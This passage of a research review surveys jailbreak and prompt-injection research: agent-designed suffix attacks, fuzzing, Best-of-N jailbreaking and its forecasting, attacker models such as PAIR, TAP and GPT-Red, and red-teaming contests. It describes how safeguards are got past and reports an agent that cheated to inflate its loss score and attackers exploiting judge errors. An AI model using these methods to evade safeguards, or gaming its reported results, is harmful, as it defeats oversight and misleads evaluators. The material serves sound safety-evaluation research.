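The other main test was on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had hardened against prompt injection. The agents had developed their methods on three smaller, unrelated models, where the task was to force a model to produce random tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can lower the loss. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the attack had to make the model print one particular word instead of following its user's instruction. The best of the agents' methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with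 82% for the best earlier method. The attack worked directly on tokens, and some of the suffixes might change if converted to text, so an attacker who can only supply text could do worse.

The March version reported much lower scores for the earlier methods, at most 10% on the safeguard and 56% on the hardened model. The size of the agents' lead clearly depends on which earlier methods the team runs and how. Panfilov and colleagues warn against comparing a new attack with untuned ones, and they used Optuna, a standard program for finding good settings, to tune the 25 best earlier methods. With 100 trials for each method on Qwen-2.5-7B, Optuna's lowest loss was 1.41. The agent beat this by its sixth experiment and eventually reached 0.12.

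On unseen random targets, averaged over five models, the best earlier method had a loss of 3.23 with its original settings. The best tuned method scored 2.51, and the best agent-designed methods scored 1.85. Ordinary tuning therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The results for each model are also less one-sided than the averages:

| Target model | Best earlier method, original settings | Best earlier method, tuned | Best agent-designed method |
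|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.40 |

Lower scores are better, and the agents had the lowest on three of the five models. On Llama-2-7B they lost to a tuned version of plain GCG, even though they had used that model during development. On Gemma-2-2B they lost to a 2024 method with its original settings.

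Most of the agents' versions changed only settings, and most of the rest combined published ideas. The team saw no fundamentally new algorithm. When they removed the library of earlier methods, the best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, worse than Optuna achieved by tuning the old methods. As average losses per token, these correspond to a typical probability of about 89% for each target token with the library and 12% without it.

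The agents also needed supervision. After about 95 versions in one run against the safeguard, the agent began to cheat, for instance by trying many random seeds or starting each search from a suffix that an earlier run had found. Its reported loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the gain didn't carry over to unseen requests.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that attack design doesn't depend on particular people. Agents built on two models, Claude and Kimi K2.6, separately arrived at the same combination of two published methods, with slightly different settings. Each run needed an ordinary $20 to $200 subscription and five graphics processors. The dependence on the library is a weaker argument for craft than it may seem, because established sciences also build on published work. But people invented the methods in that library, chose the objective, and recognised the cheating. The experiment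 shows that agents can combine and tune existing methods when they have a reliable score to improve, but it doesn't show whether they could have invented GCG.

It also puts an upper limit on the older attacks' detection power, meaning their chance of finding a working suffix when one exists. At least 32 of the 40 requests had a suffix that would get them past the safeguard, and the best earlier method found one for 19, so its detection power within that budget was at most about 59%. Text attacks still have no counterpart to the 100,000 restarts that gave image researchers reason to think a longer search would find little more.

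## Experiments with fuzzing and random search

Random search, which descends from software fuzzing, makes it easier to estimate what a longer search would find, because a short run gives evidence about a long one if every attempt is an independent draw. It can also work with only black-box access to the target.

### Fuzzing ordinary software

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) credits Miller and colleagues with first proposing fuzzing in 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program random inputs and records the ones that make it crash. The tester needs no theory about where the bugs are, and a crash is easy to recognize.

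Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program. Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file passes all four checks about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Almost every test therefore runs the same few lines of code.

Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as AFL, record which parts of the code each input reaches. They start with a pool of inputs, called seeds, and repeatedly pick one, mutate it and run the program. If the mutant reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool, even when the program didn't crash. In the four-byte example, the fuzzer keeps a file with one correct byte and mutates it further, so it needs thousands of attempts instead of billions.

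Coverage also helps testers interpret a null result. If a fuzzer finds no crash but has reached only 40% of the code, it hasn't tested the other 60%. Even full coverage doesn't prove that a program is sound, since a line may fail only for certain values.

### What could count as coverage in a language model

A language model doesn't crash when it gives a harmful answer, so a judge has to decide what counts as a failure, and judges make mistakes. Code coverage is harder to replace, because nearly every prompt, even "hello", passes through the same layers of arithmetic and executes almost the whole program.

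As a substitute for code coverage, researchers have measured activity in the model's neurons, the small units whose outputs make up its internal state. The simplest measure, neuron coverage (2017), is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts activate neurons differently enough for a classifier to distinguish them with about 94% accuracy. They ruled out several finer measures because these require each neuron's normal range across the training data, and storing the internal states for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes.

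A measure that distinguishes jailbreaks from ordinary prompts can still be a poor guide to finding new jailbreaks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage on ordinary language tasks, where a failure is a small change of wording that makes the model give a different answer. Inputs that caused such failures added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless noise did. In fuzzing runs of 10,000 inputs each, random mutation produced 1,589 failures, guidance by simple neuron coverage produced 1,604, and guidance by three measures together produced 2,045. Coverage helped somewhat, but far less than in the four-byte example.

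In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure only the internal activity that matters for safety. They ran 100 harmful prompts through a model, found the 64 directions in which its internal states varied most, and scored a test set by how many of those directions, and combinations of them, the test set activated. They used three open models of about 7 billion parameters. On one benchmark, adding harmless prompts to a test set raised the older neuron-based scores by an average of 21.6%, but the new score by only 0.8%.

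The new score was less good at telling working attacks from plain harmful requests. Adding successful jailbreaks raised it by 7.7%, while adding the same number of plain requests raised it by 5.8%. On Vicuna, one of the three models, both raised it by 7.6%. More fundamentally, the 64 directions come from harmful prompts that people already had, so a high score doesn't rule out a kind of attack missing from that sample. Code coverage in software, by contrast, exposes untested lines whether or not anyone suspects a bug there.

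### GPTFuzzer and probability-guided search

GPTFuzzer (Yu et al., 2023) copies the fuzzing loop but doesn't measure coverage. Its seeds are jailbreak templates that people had posted online, each with a placeholder for a harmful question. In each round, the program picks a template, rewrites it, inserts the question and sends the result to the target. It adds the new template to the pool only if a judge model classifies the reply as a successful attack.

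The program has to divide its attempts between templates that have worked and templates it has hardly tried. One selection rule that Yu and colleagues used gives each template the score

r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward, n is how often the program has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets the weight on exploration. If c is 0.5, then after 50 rounds a template that has averaged 0.5 over 20 uses scores 0.81, while one that has averaged 0.3 over two uses scores 1.11, so the program picks the second one next. Yu and colleagues found that this rule could get stuck on the descendants of one early success, so they designed a variant that explores the family tree of templates more widely.

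GPTFuzzer succeeded more than 90% of the time against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when it started from templates that had failed. Its templates also worked on models it hadn't searched against, with success rates of 90% on Claude 2, 95% on PaLM2 and 61% on Bard. Nearly all the suffixes that Zou and colleagues found by gradient search had failed on Claude 2, though the two tests aren't strictly comparable. *TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later fuzzer from Amazon that had a success rate of at least 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

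These programs need little skill to run, but they start from people's ideas. Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on one version of ChatGPT and failed on the next until they added some text at the beginning. Fuzzing is well suited to finding such variations on a known attack. Its success shows that patching known templates isn't enough, but not that a fuzzer would have invented them.

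GPTFuzzer also gets little information from failed attempts, because it counts near misses and hopeless attempts alike as refusals. Some models reveal the probability of each possible next token, which gives a search finer feedback. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used these probabilities in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (ICLR 2025). Their search changes a suffix at random and keeps a change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. It reached 100% success, with GPT-4 as the judge, on models including Llama-2-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The search was simple, but it started from a prompt template that the researchers had written by hand and sometimes adapted to the target. Claude models didn't reveal the probabilities, so the team attacked them in other ways.

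### How newer models fare

A fuzzer with access to a model's internals can get graded feedback without waiting for a response. In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on neurons that respond to harmful requests. The classifier produces an alarm score between 0 and 1 before the model starts responding, and the fuzzer keeps the prompt changes that lower it. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, the score averaged 0.94 for failed jailbreaks and 0.56 for successful ones.

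The team tested this method and older attacks on 100 harmful questions. LLM-Fuzzer, one of the older attacks, chooses its seeds the same way GPTFuzzer does. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method found a jailbreak.

| Target model | Released | GCG | LLM-Fuzzer | NeuronFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | January 2025 | 19% | 93% | 100% |
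| Gemma-3-4B | March 2025 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | 0% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | April 2026 | 28% | 49% | 76% |

The two newest models resisted the older attacks much better, but much of that resistance disappeared when the search improved. On GPT-OSS-20B, jailbreaks existed for at least 96 questions and LLM-Fuzzer found them for 48, so its detection power in that test was at most 50%.

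All five models are small and open, and NeuronFuzz needs access to their weights. Its templates also worked on models that were not used in the search, including Grok-4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash. Across six proprietary models, a single template succeeded on 44% of questions on average, and at least one of the best five templates succeeded on 60%.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the letters and capitals in a harmful request and sent it to the model. They repeated this with fresh changes until a response counted as harmful or they had used all N attempts. The method has no seed pool and no feedback to guide it.

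The experiments used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and the researchers checked apparent successes by hand. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% of requests to GPT-4o. A single unmodified request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 0.6% of the time. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, a defence designed to withstand jailbreaks.

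The altered prompts that worked had nothing obvious in common. When Hughes and colleagues resent the successful text prompts, only 46% of the responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% from Gemini 1.5 Pro were harmful. Still, with 500 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, randomly altered requests succeeded 3.5 times as often as the same request repeated unchanged.

An individual Best-of-N jailbreak is therefore hard to reproduce, but the success rate over thousands of attempts should be much steadier. Another person with no talent for persuasion can run the same program and expect a similar rate, so Best-of-N depends less on particular people than any other attack on language models described so far.

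Hughes and colleagues also found that the success rate rose with N in a regular way, approximately following

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests still unbroken. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by roughly the same number, a pattern called a power law. Using the first 1,000 attempts on text, the team forecast the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

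### How a spread of chances produces a power law

A power law is surprising here, because a single request should behave differently. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt on a request independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law.

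The formula assumes that the attempts are separate. If neither the prompt nor the model's answer varies, 1,000 attempts amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by counting the distinct responses among the N attempts.

The power law appears when you average over requests of very different difficulty. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt, a quarter have a 1% chance, an eighth 0.1%, and so on. The share still unbroken is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000.

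It halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. Each request still follows its own exponential curve. The easy ones break early, so the average depends more on the hard ones as attempts increase. The exponent therefore depends on how many very hard requests the set contains, and another set could give a different exponent for the same model.

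### Forecasting from a small sample

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests unbroken after N attempts is then approximately

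[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent is α, which describes how thinly the requests are spread near a zero chance of success. A small α means many nearly unbreakable requests and slow progress for the attacker.

To forecast the share of requests that will remain unbroken after N attempts, a tester makes n attempts on each request, estimates α from the number of successes, and multiplies the share still unbroken by (n/N)^α. If 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast is that 15% will remain unbroken after 1,000.

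Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 requests with three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that a request that fails 100 times will never succeed, was off by 12.04 points. In five of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the true rate was above 98%. Without those five, SABER's mean error was still only 2.3 points.

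The experiment also shows that a ranking of attacks can depend on how many attempts each one gets, so testing a single attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that uses a model trained to write suffixes beat random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes were ahead by the fifteenth.

### The trap model's challenge to the power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. The paper adapts a trap model from the physics of glass, in which a particle has to cross a barrier to escape from a trap. Here the escape is from refusal to a harmful answer, and its probability for a given request and alteration is

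p = e^(−A − η/T)

with a maximum of 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request, η is a further barrier that varies randomly with the alteration, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Five numbers describe how these barriers vary within and between requests for a given model.

In this model, the chances are approximately log-normal across requests, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than under a Beta distribution. The power-law exponent for the fall in the unbroken share therefore keeps rising as N grows. In one of Biroli's experiments, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

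Halder and colleagues had earlier reported that the power law changes to exponential decline when N is large. Biroli attributes this change to small sets of prompts. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the average follows that prompt's exponential curve. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the prompts, the change came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

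The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and up to 400 harmful prompts. Most added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the prompt's text, though a smaller test with altered characters supported the same structure. For two Qwen models, Biroli fitted the trap model to 100 alterations per prompt and forecast the share of prompts still unbroken after up to 10,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution that SABER uses.

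This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it didn't reduce the amount of testing. The fit used 30,000 responses per prompt (300 to each alteration), while the run it forecast needed only 10,000. The results also depend on what the judge counts as harmful. In a blind check of one model's responses, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful verdicts, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The trap model forecast both judges' verdicts about equally well, though with different constants.

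### How far the predictions reach

SABER and the trap model conflict less than their equations suggest. On the smaller Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and SABER's tests extended only to 1,000. A slowly rising exponent is hard to distinguish from a constant one over such a short range. A rising exponent would also make power-law forecasts too low, as many were. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break, and nine of SABER's twelve forecasts fell below the true rate.

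Both methods meet part of the requirement that a science predict unseen cases. A tester can forecast what more attempts will achieve if the model, attack, judge and kind of request stay the same. The trap model also predicted results for prompts left out of the fit and new temperature settings. Some knowledge carries over between models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each took to succeed, and most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same order.

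The number of attempts needed varied much more between models, and none of this work predicts it for a model nobody has attacked yet. A better attack also changes the curve. When Hughes and colleagues placed many examples of compliance before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed to reach 74% success fell from about 6,000 to 274. A forecast based on plain Best-of-N would have greatly underestimated how quickly this attack succeeds.

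## Experiments with language models as attackers

Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can base its next attempt on the wording of a refusal, much as a person would. This makes it the closest automated substitute for a human red-teamer, and a good way to test whether a red-teamer's skill can be turned into a procedure.

### From generated questions to PAIR and TAP

The first systems made little use of the target model's replies. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions (3.7%). Nobody had to write questions by hand, but the attacker wrote each one without access to the chatbot's answers to the others.

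*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the reply and the score, assesses its progress and writes a new prompt. The target receives only the latest prompt, with no record of earlier attempts.

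PAIR tried 100 harmful requests on each model, with at most 90 prompts per request, and succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama-2 and none with Claude 2. GCG, the gradient attack, succeeded on 56% with Vicuna and used thousands of times as many queries. PAIR's true rates were probably somewhat higher, because Chao and colleagues chose a judge that seldom mistook a harmless reply for a harmful one but missed 47% of the jailbreaks in a comparison with three expert annotators.

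PAIR divided its 90 prompts into 30 separate conversations of three rounds each. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better way to divide the effort, called TAP, in which the attacker writes several variations at each step. A second model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, then scores the target's replies and keeps the best prompts for the next step. TAP succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 48% when the attacker wrote only one variation per step. Without the discarding, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

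### What the attacker learns from a reply

A refusal may show an attacker which part of a request triggered it, or that the target would help with the rest. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much this information helps an attacker, using a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each scenario, the target has an ordinary job, such as deciding whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker controls one piece of the text the target reads. The attacker wins if the target's output breaks a set rule. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles in all nine pairings, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each.

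Counting only the first round, the attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4, and succeeded 1.0% of the time against Gemini. After 15 rounds the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, all attackers had 15 attempts per battle. Those that could see their earlier prompts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none of 36. Some of this advantage may come from not repeating failed ideas, since attackers without the history couldn't see what they had already tried.

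The benchmark may exaggerate how much later rounds usually matter, because its designers revised the scenarios to let attacks succeed over several rounds. But an OpenAI team got a similar result on different tasks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave the same attacker model a fixed number of queries, to use either for independent attempts or for refining its attacks in sequence. Refinement succeeded more often, especially when more queries were allowed.

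### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker's weights stay the same, so it starts afresh with each new request. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. Perez and colleagues used the reward

−log(1 − r)

where r is the classifier's probability that the target's reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 when r is 50% and 4.6 when r is 99%, so the attacker gains most from replies that the classifier is sure about.

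The trained attacker got offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". They were mostly versions of one productive question, about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Perez and colleagues could keep the questions more varied by penalising the attacker for moving away from its starting model, but the attacker then got fewer offensive replies. A high success rate can therefore come from testing one weakness thoroughly and the rest of the model's behaviour hardly at all.

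Wallace and colleagues ran into the same problem with GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it used for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection. It earns a reward when its injected text makes the target do something forbidden, such as leaking private data, and nothing if it breaks the rules about which text it may change. The targets train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. In early runs with a single target, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many targets with different weaknesses encouraged it to probe each one. After one run with nine targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

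An attacker can also earn reward from the judge's mistakes. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a reply in which Llama 2 politely explains that cats can't be friends with humans, which the classifier gave a 99% probability of being toxic. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target had instructions not to use Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the answer as a violation. More training makes such errors more common among the apparent successes, because the attacker learns to exploit them.

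### Predicting success from ability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule that would let testers predict an attacker's success from general ability before running an attack. They fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for lack of skill, and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. For each pair, they ran up to four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful requests and kept the highest success rate. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

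The success rate (ASR) approximately followed

logit(ASR) = k[logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

where a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The constants differ between targets, with median values of 1.73 for k and −0.79 for b. With these values, an attacker that scores the same as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 89.8%, the figure the team assumed for a human red-teamer, succeeds on 64% against a target that scores 80%, but on only 11% against one that scores 95%.

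The rule passed one test on new data, in which a curve fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for closed models from Google and OpenAI. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than the rule predicted from their exam scores. The forecast for people is much weaker than the one for models, because no people took part in the experiments and an exam score is a crude measure of a person's skill at breaking models.

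Attackers can also fail for reasons that an exam doesn't measure. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine targets in ten-turn conversations. The test used 70 harmful requests, and an attack succeeded only if the reply got the top harm score. The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that, for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The targets varied just as widely, with the attackers together succeeding on 90% of the requests against DeepSeek-V3 and 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet.

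The 2026 studies test the rule only indirectly, but they suggest that it applies mainly to models not trained to attack. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. On ten data-theft tasks, the two models did about equally well on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that trained attackers with only a billion parameters can jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that specialised training might break their rule. Even without such training, attack skill varies between leading models. In the ICML benchmark, Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17, though some of that gap may be due to refusals to attack.

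### The HackAgent study

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests using HackAgent, an open-source red-teaming toolkit. The June version covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The attackers were open Qwen models without safety restrictions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

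| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (some categories only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

In total, Franco confirmed 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises rarely worked, so a tester who used only those would have judged Opus 4.8 about fifty times as resistant as TAP showed it to be.

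Feedback helped much less against Fable 5.1, where a single persuasive rewording did nearly as well as TAP. About half of TAP's successes against both Fable models came in its first round, whereas first attempts in the ICML benchmark almost always failed. These results are compatible because the two studies tested different tasks and TAP tries several prompts per round. They show that the value of extra rounds depends heavily on the task and the target.

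Part of Fable 5's advantage came from giving no answer more often. It responded to 56% of prompts in the TAP and rewording tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got a response, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. The lower overall success rate is still a benefit, since an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was harder to manipulate when it did respond.

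Franco sent five judge models from different companies every reply that the attack's own scorer had flagged, and counted a reply as a success only if at least four judges rated it harmful. The panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged PAIR replies from Opus 4.8 and 93.8% of the flagged TAP replies from Fable 5.1. The strictest judge rated 20% of all flagged replies harmful, and the most lenient 66.5%. Requiring all five to agree would cut the combined success rate for TAP and rewording on Opus 4.8 from 5.76% to 1.37%.

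Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every voting rule, so its lead is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. The order of the other two depends on the rule, and Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. The panel couldn't recover successes that the first scorer had missed, and nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand.

### Craft in a form that can be copied

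Much of the skill in these systems came from people. PAIR's attacker follows instructions that Chao and colleagues based on three tactics, which are logical appeals, claims of authority and role-play. Hagendorff and colleagues found that the reasoning models they used as attackers mostly took strategies from their instructions and added little of their own. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that selects from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways to transform a prompt. It had a success rate of about 85% on Meta's Llama Scout, and its operator wrote no code. Such an agent lets a novice use expert techniques, but it depends on experts to keep supplying them.

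GPT-Red is better evidence that an attacker can find techniques on its own. It began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later developed a more complex kind of attack that was new to the team. Another group independently discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time, which suggests that it exploits a real regularity in how models process text. Wallace and colleagues could describe this attack after seeing it, but most of what GPT-Red learned exists only as weights and remains unstated, like the skill of Polanyi's cyclist.

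The weights can be copied exactly, unlike the cyclist's skill. Anyone who has them can run the same attacker thousands of times and measure its detection power by counting how many flaws it finds in models where flaws have been planted. A trained attacker can therefore meet the test of working without particular people, even if nobody can write down its method. But people without the weights can't repeat the search, and attackers soon go out of date. Franco replaced the first attacker after a few months because it was no longer the strongest available, which made the results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 harder to compare.

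### Null results when attackers keep improving

If one attacker model fails to break a target, another may still succeed. In the ICML benchmark, GPT-5.4 broke Gemini in two of the 21 scenarios, while the three attackers together broke it in twelve. The attacker with the best overall record can also miss weaknesses. Opus won the most battles, but in a scenario about a merchant in a game, it won none of its ten against GPT-5.4 and Gemini, while GPT-5.4 as the attacker won eight of ten. Opus did find that weakness in a later experiment with more battles.

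A low success rate is also hard to interpret if the target has trained against the same attacker. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, but in one test it succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which had trained on its attacks. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks, datasets and a domain that they had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, depending on the set, though grading errors account for some of the failures. The success rate below 4% is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it would work against a model that attacks differently.

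The results of even a well-calibrated search become outdated as attackers improve. On Panfilov and colleagues' median curve, an attacker that scores 80% on the exam succeeds on 20% of requests to a target that scores 85%. If a model that scores 90% comes out six months later, the predicted success rate against the same target rises to 50%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. A company that runs its own model can retest it and add safeguards if the new attacker succeeds, but the developer of an open-weight model can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

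## Contests and interviews with human red-teamers

Many automated attackers start from something people invented, such as a template or a list of persuasive tactics. Public contests give some idea of how many people can invent such things, and interviews show how well the inventors can explain what they do.

### From paid crowds to prize contests

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the early large exercises, in which Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to talk chatbots into saying harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of four kinds and three sizes, and rated about 35% of their attacks successful.

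Those ratings were not very reliable. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations, and the agreement between them and the original attackers was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on just whether the attack had worked was higher, at 0.49. The findings also depended on the measure. Harmfulness scores from a separate model indicated that chatbots trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

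Later contests set narrower goals. In HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition in 2023, contestants worked through ten levels with different obstacles, and the goal was nearly always to make a model print one fixed phrase. This makes success easy to judge in most cases, but *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) questions whether such a goal changes the strategies people use. Two other events in 2023 attracted more of the public. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players attacked defences written by other players, so a successful attack there is little evidence of what a developer's safeguard can withstand. At DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, visitors attacked chatbots from several companies.

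The security company Gray Swan then ran contests on agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email and databases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several AI companies sponsored the contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long contest in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a three-week contest in late 2025.

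| Exercise | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Targets | Pay or prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 | About 35%, by their own rating | 4 kinds of model in 3 sizes | Mostly $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (3.4%) | 22 models, 44 scenarios | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) | 13 models, 41 scenarios | $40,000 |

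The two Gray Swan percentages are close, but the tasks differed. In the later contest, every attack was a prompt injection. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the agent's final reply from revealing this.

Prizes also reward contestants for fooling the judge. In the spring contest, one contestant had to make a model speak French against its instructions, and the automated judge accepted a response that repeated "week-end" a hundred times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes several such cases, but doesn't estimate how many of the 62,000 successes were like this.

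Gray Swan has kept running the injection contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026, along with a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies deploy.

### How unequal the attackers were

A few people make most of the attacks. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers made some 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, compared with 28 each for the rest. In Gray Swan's injection contest, the top 50 of 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, averaging roughly 4,800 attempts each, while everyone else averaged 80.

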